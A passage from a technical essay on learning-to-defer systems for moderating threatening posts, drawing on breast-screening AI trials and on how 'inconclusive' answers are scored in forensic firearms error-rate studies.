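Suppose the outputs for a real threat are 0.4 for "threat", 0.3 for "not" and 0.3 for "defer". If the moderator labelled the post correctly, the loss is 0.92 + 1.20 = 2.12, and training raises both "threat" and "defer". If she labelled it incorrectly, the second term disappears, and training raises "threat" at the expense of "defer". Over many posts, the system learns to defer more where she is reliable.

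Each training record therefore needs the moderator's own label as well as the reference label. If a project keeps only the reference label, the system cannot learn where she makes mistakes.

Her label also must not have helped produce the reference label. Suppose annotators are evenly split on some kind of post and the reference label is the majority vote of three of them. A moderator who isn't one of the three will match it 50% of the time, but one who is will match it 75% of the time, because her own vote counts towards it. If she was the only annotator, she will match it every time, and the system will learn to send her everything.

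### When the moderators are as divided as the annotators

Contested posts cause a deeper problem. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a certain kind of post a threat, and the moderators are similar people with the same information. As in the earlier calibration example, always answering "threat" matches the majority of a large panel every time and a randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time. A classifier can learn to do that, while a moderator matches the majority 60% of the time and a randomly chosen annotator only

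0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time. Whichever of the two supplies the reference label, the system should keep the post. A single person can't beat the most popular answer at predicting what other people would say, so learning to defer can leave software to decide the very posts that people dispute.

Overriding the system and sending each contested post to one moderator isn't much better, because whoever was on shift would determine which two posters in five were cleared and which three were accused. A referral is more useful if the reviewer has something the annotators lacked, such as the rest of the thread, the authority to settle what the rule means, or colleagues to discuss the post with under one of the adjudication procedures.

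The system in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) chooses both an expert and what extra information to show that expert, and each choice adds a penalty to the loss. Information is worth retrieving when it reduces the expected loss by more than its penalty. Suppose a mistake adds 2 units of loss and retrieving a thread adds 0.3. If the thread cuts one moderator's error rate from 40% to 10%, it reduces the expected loss by 0.6 units and is worth retrieving. For a moderator who already knows the thread, retrieving it adds 0.3 units without reducing errors.

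The method had the lowest average loss at every fee tested on two datasets. However, its training requires every expert to answer every training case without the extra information, which costs much more when the experts are lawyers than when they are software.

### Several experts, and experts who tire

Most platforms have many moderators, so the router must also choose among them. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that the standard training method often does worse as the pool grows, even though the system can ignore anyone it doesn't need.

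The cause is the loss term that rewards "defer" when an expert is right. With several experts, the loss has one such term for each, so training in effect divides each label's probability by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. Suppose a post has a 70% chance of being a threat, and every expert is right 80% of the time.

| Experts | Divide by | Training target for "threat" | Training target for "not" | Gap |
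|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

"Threat" is still ahead with eight experts, but by so little that a model trained on limited data can easily confuse the two. To fix this, Liu and colleagues reward only one expert per case, the one the system rates most reliable among those who got it right. The figures below are error rates for the whole system, using one of the two versions of the loss they tested.

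| Dataset | Experts | Standard method | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, simulated dog experts | 4 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| ImageNet, simulated dog experts | 20 | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| MiceBone, real experts | 2 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| MiceBone, real experts | 8 | 16.7% | 13.4% |
| Chaoyang, real experts | 2 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Chaoyang, real experts | 8 | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The remedy helps, but on Chaoyang the error rate still rises as experts join. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, find that whenever several experts are right, the remedy rewards one and pushes down the rest, so a small early lead can grow until the system stops using a good expert. They also show that the standard method concentrates on easy cases. If six of eight experts are right about a post, that post influences the model seven times as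 much as in ordinary training, although routing matters most for posts that divide experts.

Their alternative estimates the label probabilities and each expert's chance of being right separately. In their tests, it was the only method that stayed stable as the pool of experts grew, kept using rare specialists, and beat a classifier working alone on every real dataset. A rare specialist could be the only moderator who reads a particular language, so losing her would be serious.

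People's reliability also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In a public set of image labels, they found nine annotators who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Their system learns a person's usual pattern over time and updates it with that person's recent results.

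They tested it on 24,783 tweets that earlier annotators had labelled as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. The moderators were simulated.

| How the simulated moderator changes | Accuracy with ordinary deferral | Accuracy when the system tracks the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gets steadily worse | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Warms up, then tires | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Improves with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

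This is weak evidence about moderation. The simulated moderator is equally likely to be right about every tweet at a given moment, so the data contain no tweets that people find especially hard or disputed. An image experiment that replayed three real annotators' answers is more persuasive. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use the tracking records to monitor workers, and that the software takes over more cases as people tire, which reduces human oversight. In legal work, the system could also mistake a narrower reading of the rule for fatigue.

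### Breast screening

The best evidence on referral in practice comes from breast screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Only about six in 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer, so software that recognises clear scans could save radiologists a lot of reading.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated such a system on past German scans. The software used two thresholds, as in Chow's rule. It cleared scans that scored below the lower threshold and flagged those above the upper one. For scans in between, the radiologist's original decision stood. The table shows results for two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

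| | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Software with referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The software was worse than the radiologist overall but better on the scans it classified with high confidence. It correctly cleared 63% of scans by itself. These figures leave out cancers that both of the original radiologists missed, because the dataset contained only cancers found at screening. The software's maker, Vara, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

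*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRAIM study, which then put the same approach into use. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. The software tagged 57% of scans as normal, but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the software had classified as highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or reject the alert.

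Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software, which made the two groups hard to compare. Some used the new viewer to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their old one for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without software. After a statistical correction for this, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 5.7 in the other group, and they recalled slightly fewer women in the software group for further tests. The correction seems careful, but it can't replace random assignment.

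The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI software. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read scans that the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with the software, and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, had cancer diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening. The trial showed that the new procedure was not appreciably worse on this measure, but the lower rate with the software could be due to chance. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

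A Spanish trial went further and left low-risk scans to the software alone. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports results for 31,301 women. The table compares the three studies, and its detection and workload figures for MASAI come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| Study | Who reads the scans that look clear | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with software | Women recalled, without and with software | Change in reading workload |
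|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | 5.7 and 6.7 | 3.8% and 3.7% | Not measured |
| MASAI | One radiologist | 5.0 and 6.4 | No significant rise | −44% |
| Spanish trial | Nobody | 6.3 and 7.3 | 4.8% and 5.5% | −64% |

Only the Spanish trial tested a classifier that decides clear cases by itself, and more women in that trial were recalled for further tests. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal in PRAIM, detection would still have been 17% higher than without software, and recalls 15% lower.

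A threshold set for one place or software version may not suit another. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that an update raised the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score from 87% to 94%. Under MASAI's procedure, an update like that would change which women get a second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's system live at 12 sites in the British health service, the thresholds needed resetting because the scans differed from earlier ones. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that MASAI used one type of machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. A British trial described in BriefTea's *Cambridge trials AI as second reader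 for NHS breast screening* plans to invite nearly 700,000 women and should provide evidence from a different programme.

The two-threshold design could work for threats, since most posts are also clearly harmless. Checking the thresholds would be much harder than it is for scans. A biopsy or later diagnosis eventually shows whether the software cleared a scan it shouldn't have, but most unlawful threats never lead to an attack, so a year without attacks doesn't show that the platform cleared the right posts.

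### Too many referrals, and reviewers who follow the model

Chow's rule does not depend on how many moderators are available. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts a day with the same mix of scores as the invented batch. The rule sends 20,000 of them to moderators, who can read only 10,000. If the platform does nothing, the queue grows every day, and a real threat may wait in it for a week.

A better response is to raise the penalty assigned to each review until the staff can handle the number of referrals. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 narrows the range for review to scores between 0.10 and 0.50. The platform can also put the most valuable reviews first. The value of a review is the expected loss from the better automatic answer, minus the review penalty of 0.5.

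| Score | Cheaper answer without review | Its cost | Saved by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | "not" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.17 | either | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| 0.50 | "threat" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | "threat" | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Moderators should therefore start with posts that score about 0.17. Starting with scores near 0.5 is right only if both mistakes are equally bad, but many systems do so because predictions are least certain there.

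Referral also changes the mix of posts that reviewers see. In the invented batch, 15% of all posts are threats, compared with 28% of referred posts, and most of the easy posts are not referred. An error rate measured on ordinary posts will therefore probably underestimate the error rate on referred ones.

A referral adds little if the reviewer just follows the model. PRAIM's alerts were well designed in this respect because they appeared only after the radiologist had made a decision. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, so they weren't deferring blindly. The 1,077 they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were also correct, and finding out will take years of follow-up.

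The "normal" tags were riskier, since radiologists saw them before reading. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on a scan with neither a tag nor an alert, which may be sensible because the tagged scans were easier. Among scans that the software considered normal, the screening process found 20 cancers in 154,891 (1.3 per 10,000) when at least one radiologist used the new viewer, and 25 in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000) when neither did. The difference may mean nothing, because the numbers are small and the groups weren't random, but radiologists would also find fewer cancers if they deferred to the tag.

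A moderation team could copy the alerts and avoid the tags by showing the classifier's score only after the moderator has chosen a label. But if moderators know that the classifier refers only suspicious posts, a post's presence in the queue is also a hint. Mixing in some posts that the classifier confidently cleared would weaken that hint and catch some of the classifier's confident mistakes.

### Who gets a worse answer

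Letting a model decline to answer can improve average accuracy while lowering it for some groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) found that this can happen when a model relies on a misleading shortcut. For example, a classifier might learn that certain dialect words go with threats. It will then mislabel many harmless posts in that dialect with high confidence, and a reject option won't catch these errors because it removes only low-confidence answers.

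In an invented example, the classifier labels 100 posts in standard English and 100 in a dialect.

| | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 80, of which 78 right | 40, of which 20 right |
| Hesitant answers | 20, of which 12 right | 60, of which 40 right |
| Accuracy if it answers everything | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy if it declines when hesitant | 97.5% | 50% |

Declining raises overall accuracy from 75% to 82%, but it also widens the gap between the groups from 30 percentage points to 47.5. Dialect speakers get worse automatic answers than before.

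Jones and colleagues found that declining can still work well if the model is equally accurate for all groups before it declines anything. They suggest training the model with a method that focuses on the group it performs worst on, as a later survey, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), explains. Learning to defer may also help, because the router can learn that a particular moderator understands the dialect better than the classifier does.

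More recent evidence from breast screening is reassuring. The study of Google's system found no systematic differences between demographic groups. In PRAIM, detection was 12% to 23% higher with the software in every age, breast density and screening-round group that Eisemann and colleagues compared, although some of those gains could be due to chance. But neither result shows how accurate either system would be for each group on only the cases it answered.

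The final outcome also depends on how reviewers handle the declined posts. If reviewers are always right, the example has 98 correct decisions out of 100 for standard English and 80 for the dialect, so the gap shrinks from the original 30 points to 18. If they are right about 95% of the standard English posts but only 70% of the dialect ones, the totals are 97 and 62, and the gap grows to 35 points. In both cases, dialect speakers wait for a reviewer three times as often. The platform needs to measure coverage, automatic errors and reviewers' errors separately for each group to know whether its system narrows or widens the gap.

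## Scoring answers such as "inconclusive"

Anyone who measures error rates has to decide how to count the items that got no definite answer. Forensic scientists have argued about this since 2019, partly because the U.S. Supreme Court told judges in 1993 to consider a technique's error rate before admitting expert evidence. A firearms examiner who compares fired cartridge cases under a microscope can answer "identification" (the same gun fired them), "elimination" (different guns did) or "inconclusive". Although the researchers in a study know which gun fired each cartridge case, the error rate in one study can be 0.6% or 36%, depending on how they count "inconclusive".

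### One study, four error rates

For *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023), Guyll, Madon and colleagues mailed eight comparisons to each of 228 working examiners in the United States. Each comparison had three cartridge cases from one pistol and a fourth from either the same pistol or another of the same model. The examiners returned 1,811 usable answers.

| | Identification | Elimination | Inconclusive | Total |
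|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 851 | 1 | 59 | 911 |
| Different guns | 5 | 572 | 323 | 900 |

When examiners gave a definite answer, they were right more than 99% of the time for both same-gun and different-gun comparisons. But over a fifth of all answers were inconclusive. With those included in the total, examiners correctly identified 93.4% of the same-gun comparisons and eliminated only 63.5% of the different-gun ones. The error rates depend even more on how inconclusives are scored.

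| How an inconclusive counts | Error rate, same gun | Error rate, different guns |
|---|---|---|
| As missing | 1 of 852 (0.1%) | 5 of 577 (0.9%) |
| As correct | 1 of 911 (0.1%) | 5 of 900 (0.6%) |
| As an error | 60 of 911 (6.6%) | 328 of 900 (36.4%) |
| As an elimination | 60 of 911 (6.6%) | 5 of 900 (0.6%) |

Each treatment has a drawback. Leaving inconclusives out means judging examiners only on the comparisons they chose to answer. Counting them as correct gives a perfect score to an examiner who calls every comparison inconclusive, and counting them as errors penalises an examiner who honestly reports that the marks are too faint. Counting them as eliminations makes some sense to a defence lawyer, since neither answer links the suspect's gun to the crime. But it turns every inconclusive on a same-gun comparison into a missed match.

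The choice matters less when inconclusives are rarer. In a handwriting study, examiners wrongly attributed samples by different people to one writer 114 times in 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that keeping inconclusives in the total in effect counts them as correct, and that the rate without them is 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, replied that they don't count inconclusives as correct when calculating how often examiners are right, and that they had also reported the 3.6% figure. This fairly defends the full set of figures, but a judge who hears only "3.1%" can't tell that the total includes inconclusives.

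### "Inconclusive" as evidence

An inconclusive answer makes no claim about the guns, but it can still be evidence about them. Guyll and colleagues measured this with the likelihood ratio, which compares how often examiners give an answer when the same gun fired the cases and when different guns did:

likelihood ratio = P(answer | same gun) / P(answer | different guns)

A ratio of 1 means the answer isn't evidence either way. For "inconclusive", the ratio is (59/911) / (323/900) = 0.18. Examiners gave this answer about 5.5 times as often when the guns were different, which the paper rounds to six.

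Multiplying the odds that the same gun fired the cases by the ratio gives the updated odds. If other evidence puts the odds that the suspect's gun was used at 9 to 1, an inconclusive result reduces them to about 1.6 to 1, and the probability from 90% to 62%. A juror who takes "inconclusive" to mean "no information" would stay at 90%. Guyll and colleagues therefore want prosecutors to disclose inconclusive results to the defence.

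One reason for the imbalance is that 18% of the examiners never eliminated anything. They identified every same-gun pair and called every different-gun pair inconclusive, so in practice they used "inconclusive" to mean "different guns". Some laboratories forbid elimination based on fine marks alone, because wear or dirt can make one gun leave different marks.

The examiners had also graded their inconclusive answers, but Guyll and colleagues merged the grades for their analysis. Separating the grades again, using the published counts, shows the range of judgments that "inconclusive" covers.

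| Answer | Same gun | Different guns | More common for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 851 | 5 | the same gun, 168 times |
| Inconclusive, some agreement | 38 | 27 | the same gun, 1.4 times |
| Inconclusive, neither agreement nor disagreement | 19 | 86 | different guns, 4.6 times |
| Inconclusive, some disagreement | 1 | 201 | different guns, about 200 times |
| Elimination | 1 | 572 | different guns, about 580 times |

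The table omits ten inconclusives that had no grade. The figure of 200 depends on a single same-gun case, so its exact size means little, but that grade was clearly much closer to an elimination than to an uninformative answer. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* recommends that studies report the grades separately, and these counts support the recommendation.

An "inconclusive" can be evidence for or against the suspect. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, reanalysed one study of bullets and one of fingerprints. Examiners failed to reach a conclusion about three times as often when bullets came from different guns, but 2.2 times as often when fingerprints came from the same finger. The ratio also varied by pistol model in Guyll and colleagues' study. An inconclusive multiplied the odds that the guns were different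 by 3.2 for one model and by 56 for the other, although the second figure rests on only three inconclusives for same-gun pairs.

A moderation team could do the same calculation for "uncertain" labels on posts that somebody later established were threats or harmless, for example by finding the rest of the conversation. If annotators had used the label three times as often for threats as for harmless posts, the team would have a reason to review "uncertain" posts early. The calculation doesn't work for posts whose status nobody can establish.

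### Can declining to answer be a mistake?

The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive can be an error. If two cartridge cases carry enough marks for a competent examiner to decide, an examiner who answers "inconclusive" is wrong about the evidence. If such answers were never counted as errors, examiners could avoid mistakes on difficult comparisons by declining to decide. The statistician Maria Cuellar made a similar point in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*, saying that a student who answered "inconclusive" in her exam would plainly not know the answer. Dror and Scurich proposed using a panel of experts, or the consensus of a study's participants, to determine which comparisons contain enough information to decide, and so which inconclusives are justified.

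Their critics reply that an answer can be right or wrong only if it asserts something about the guns, and "inconclusive" doesn't. The proposed panel would also mark an examiner wrong for correctly identifying the gun if it had ruled that the comparison has too little information. The panel may be mistaken, and another panel might rule differently. In a commentary on Dror and Scurich's article, Weller and Morris (2020) were concerned that the proposals treat agreement between examiners as accuracy, and suggested publishing the rate of every answer for same-gun and different-gun comparisons.

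Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, try to accommodate both sides. They work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, though the paper isn't its official view. They distinguish between whether an examiner followed the method and how well the method separates same-gun pairs from different-gun pairs. They call an inconclusive "appropriate" if the method's criteria for a definite answer were not met and "inappropriate" if they were, but never correct or incorrect. An identification made without meeting the criteria is likewise inappropriate, even if it happens to be right.

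To show how well a method works, Swofford and colleagues want the full table of answers, because two error rates can hide important differences. They imagine two methods:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| First method, different sources | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Second method, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Second method, different sources | 1% | 10% | 89% |

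Both methods wrongly identify 1% of different-source pairs and wrongly exclude 1% of same-source pairs. But an inconclusive result from the first method favors different sources by a factor of four, while one from the second favors the same source by a factor of four. A juror who knew only the error rates couldn't tell which conclusion an inconclusive result supported.

This position seems the most useful, but it needs criteria specific enough to check. Firearms examiners generally look for "sufficient" agreement between marks, and they largely decide for themselves what counts as sufficient. With a criterion that loose, nearly any inconclusive can pass as appropriate, so examiners can still avoid being marked wrong by answering "inconclusive", which is what worried Dror and Scurich.

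The Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) has evidence for both camps. Forty-nine examiners made 3,156 bullet comparisons, and those who saw the same bullets reached opposite conclusions less than 1% of the time. Nearly all their disagreements were between a definite answer and an inconclusive. The group, mostly firearms examiners, thinks calling either answer wrong in such cases is an oversimplification. But most examiners who made no errors also gave more inconclusives and fewer correct answers than average. Eighteen of the 49 never excluded a pair of bullets from the same make and model of gun, even though their employers allowed it. Examiners can evidently avoid errors by being careful, by giving fewer definite answers, or both.

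The distinction between an appropriate answer and a correct one also works well for legal labels, because a supervisor can check whether an annotator followed the guidelines without knowing the right label. For example, if the guidelines allow "not enough information" only after the annotator has opened the full thread, the supervisor can check the log to see whether she opened it.

### Is the examiner or the item responsible?

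Luby and Kadane don't try to judge each inconclusive separately. They look at whether inconclusives cluster on certain examiners or on certain items. Suppose eight examiners each judge the same four items, and a quarter of all the answers are inconclusive. If two examiners answered "inconclusive" every time and the other six never did, the examiners are responsible. If all eight found the same item inconclusive and decided the rest, the item is. Real data fall in between, so they calculate the share to attribute to examiners:

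r = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

Here, examiner variance measures how much the rate of inconclusives differs between examiners, and item variance measures how much it differs between items. That share of the inconclusives is then added to the errors, and the total is called a failure rate. The figures below come from a statistical model that allows for examiners having seen different items. The bullet figures cover examiners who sometimes made eliminations based on fine marks.

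| Comparisons | Error rate as reported | Share of inconclusives attributed to examiners | Failure rate | Rate if every inconclusive is an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, same finger | 7.5% | 7% | 10.6% | 54.8% |
| Fingerprints, different fingers | 0.1% | 20% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Bullets, same gun | 3.6% | 37% | 11.6% | 25.5% |
| Bullets, different guns | 0.8% | 87% | 50.7% | 58.3% |

Fingerprint examiners mostly agreed about which prints were too poor to decide, but for bullets from different guns, the answer depended mainly on the examiner. A count of inconclusive answers wouldn't show this difference.

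It is less clear that the failure rate should replace the error rate. The share r depends on which items the researchers chose. If the items are similar in difficulty, item variance is small and more of the inconclusives are attributed to the examiners. Agreement among examiners also doesn't prove that an inconclusive was justified. Some of the bullet examiners never made eliminations on fine marks, so they answered "inconclusive" to almost every different-gun pair. Both variances for this group are close to zero, which makes the result unstable. Their failure rate is 26% when calculated from the raw variances and 99.5% when calculated from the model.

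An annotation project can use the calculation to investigate why annotators choose "uncertain" without adopting the failure rate. If "uncertain" labels cluster on certain posts, the project lead should check those posts and the guidelines. If they cluster on certain annotators, she should ask what those annotators think the label means. She needs every annotator's label on every post to do this. Luby and Kadane found that most forensic studies don't publish the equivalent data.

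### When examiners know they are being tested

As *How to make better forensic decisions* explains, examiners who can answer "inconclusive" must set two cut-offs, and they give that answer when the evidence falls between them. A classifier with a reject option works in much the same way. An examiner who moves the cut-offs further apart during a test will make fewer errors without being more skilled. A published error rate may then be a poor guide to her ordinary work, where she answers more of the difficult cases.

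The most direct evidence that this happens comes from Houston's crime laboratory, which has slipped mock cases into examiners' ordinary work since December 2015. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme. Examiners sometimes spotted the mock cases, as when one noticed that a gun smelled too old for a supposedly recent crime. According to Undark, a 2025 analysis led by Scurich found that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had recognised a test.

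The direction of the effect is plausible, but the estimate is shaky. Only three of 11 examiners recognised tests, all in one laboratory, and the tests they recognised weren't a random selection. Mock evidence that looks odd enough to be recognised may also be harder to compare. Guyll told Undark that several problems prevent firm conclusions, and the journal that published the analysis has begun investigating concerns about it.

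Other evidence is indirect. In a survey, examiners estimated that they found about 20% of their ordinary cases inconclusive, while rates in some studies have exceeded 50%. But researchers often choose difficult items, which would raise the rate even if examiners behaved normally. Luby and Kadane add that an experiment might make examiners bolder, since their mistakes can't send anyone to prison. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, the bullet study that they reanalysed, used volunteers who knew they were taking part. It argues that there is no empirical basis for assuming volunteers perform better than other examiners.

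*Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), by statisticians including Cuellar and Luby, concludes that all the studies it reviewed have such serious flaws that examiners' error rates remain unknown. Cuellar told Undark that this doesn't mean the rates are high.

Moderators and annotators have the same reason to be cautious when they think someone is grading them, as do people whose pay depends on hidden test questions. A project can check whether this caution affects labels by announcing some tests and hiding others of the same difficulty in the normal queue. If the announced tests get many more "uncertain" labels, accuracy on them won't be a reliable measure of accuracy in everyday work.

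### When the reference label is uncertain

In the cartridge study, answers can be checked against a record made when the guns were fired. The river letter has no such record. Its reference label comes from annotators who may have disagreed with each other, so a classifier that contradicts the label isn't necessarily wrong.

Suppose engineers test a classifier on 1,000 posts. Annotators agreed on 850 and were divided on 150.

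| Annotators' view | Posts | Classifier answers "threat" | Classifier answers "not" | Classifier declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed: threat | 150 | 120 | 6 | 24 |
| Agreed: not a threat | 700 | 14 | 616 | 70 |
| Disputed | 150 | 60 | 30 | 60 |

On the disputed posts, 54 of the classifier's 90 definite answers match the majority label and 36 don't. The engineers could report any of these error rates:

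| What the engineers count | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Definite answers on agreed posts only | 20 of 756 (2.6%) |
| Definite answers on all posts | 56 of 846 (6.6%) |
| All posts, with declining counted as an error | 210 of 1,000 (21.0%) |

Removing the disputed posts cuts the error rate from 6.6% to 2.6% and raises coverage from 85% to 89%, although the classifier hasn't changed and will still receive such posts in use. The effect can be large with real data. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) cites a 2020 study with 100 labels per item, in which language models were almost perfect on items that people agreed about and no better than chance on items they disagreed about.

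It seems harsh to call an answer a mistake when two out of five annotators gave it too, and this is a reason to report disputed posts separately. Deleting them would hide whether the classifier declined to answer or confidently picked a side.

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023), David Stutz and colleagues at Google kept the disputed cases when they scored software that classifies skin conditions from photographs. Several dermatologists had each listed the conditions they considered possible, in order of likelihood. Engineers usually merge such lists into one diagnosis and treat it as certain. The team instead used a statistical model to estimate how probable each condition was, and how far off that estimate might be given how few experts had looked. They drew many plausible sets of probabilities from the model, scored the software against each set, and averaged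 the results. The diagnosis was significantly uncertain for many of the photographs, and the usual method had overestimated the software's performance.

In the earlier voting example, the definite votes on the three posts were 5–0, 3–2 and 2–1 for "threat". A classifier that answers "threat" each time scores 100% against these majority labels, but another group of annotators might have had a different majority. If every possible split in the wider pool was equally likely beforehand, the chance that most of the pool would say "threat" is 98% for Post 1, 66% for Post 2 and 69% for Post 3. The classifier's expected score against the pool's majority labels is the average of these, 78%.

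The 78% figure is less misleading than 100%, but it measures agreement with what annotators in general would say. If most annotators misunderstand the law on threats, sampling more of their opinions won't reveal the error.

### A cost for each case

Kang and Mussmann keep disputed cases in the test but count mistakes on them for less. Their formula sets the cost of a mistake by the annotators' votes:

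cost = | ln( (votes for "yes" + 1) / (votes for "no" + 1) ) |

The penalty for a mistake is ln(11/1) = 2.40 on a post with a 10–0 vote and ln(7/5) = 0.34, about a seventh as much, on a post with a 6–4 vote. A classifier's score is the total penalty for its mistakes divided by the penalty for getting every post wrong. Suppose a test has 50 posts with a 10–0 vote and 50 with a 6–4 vote, and two classifiers each make ten mistakes.

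| | Ordinary error rate | Cost-weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten mistakes on 6–4 posts | 10% | 2.5% |
| All ten mistakes on 10–0 posts | 10% | 17.5% |

Most people would prefer the first classifier, but the ordinary error rate doesn't distinguish between the two. On a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity, a simple classifier had an ordinary error rate of 5.3% and a cost-weighted rate of 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on comments that had divided people. For photographs of wild and cultivated plants, where the costs came from a language model's confidence, the two rates were much closer, at 11.7% and 10.4%. Using the costs in training gave no consistent benefit.

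The formula gives mistakes less weight when annotators disagree, which is a serious weakness for legal and moral categories. Ten lawyers might split six to four over whether the man on the roof is a civilian, and a mistake could still kill him. A 5–5 split gets a weight of ln(6/6) = 0, so the most evenly divided cases drop out of the score, which brings back the problem of removing them. The weight also depends on the number of annotators: a unanimous vote of three gets 1.39, while a unanimous vote of ten gets 2.40. If a project asks more people about posts that mention schools, unanimous posts about schools will count for more.

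Kang and Mussmann's framework also accepts costs from other sources, such as ratings by a single annotator. For threats or targets, it would be better to have someone rate the harm a wrong answer would do and to record the annotators' agreement separately, so that a disputed high-stakes case keeps its weight.

### What to report

No single score works for every reader, since a defence lawyer, a school and a platform worry about different mistakes. Each can calculate the rate they need from a table like the one for the 1,000 posts. A shorter summary should include at least the following.

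- Coverage, for agreed and disputed cases separately. In the example it is 89% for agreed posts and only 60% for disputed ones.
- Error among definite answers, with each kind of mistake counted separately and the total it was divided by. On agreed posts, the classifier missed 6 of the 126 threats it answered and wrongly flagged 14 of the 630 harmless posts.
- Results on disputed cases, including how the annotators split and how often the classifier declined, picked the majority's label or picked the minority's. If the engineers removed any cases from the test, they should say how many and why.
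- Who set the reference label: how many people, with what training or legal authority, and whether they could answer "undecidable". Readers also need to know whether those people had seen the classifier's answer first.
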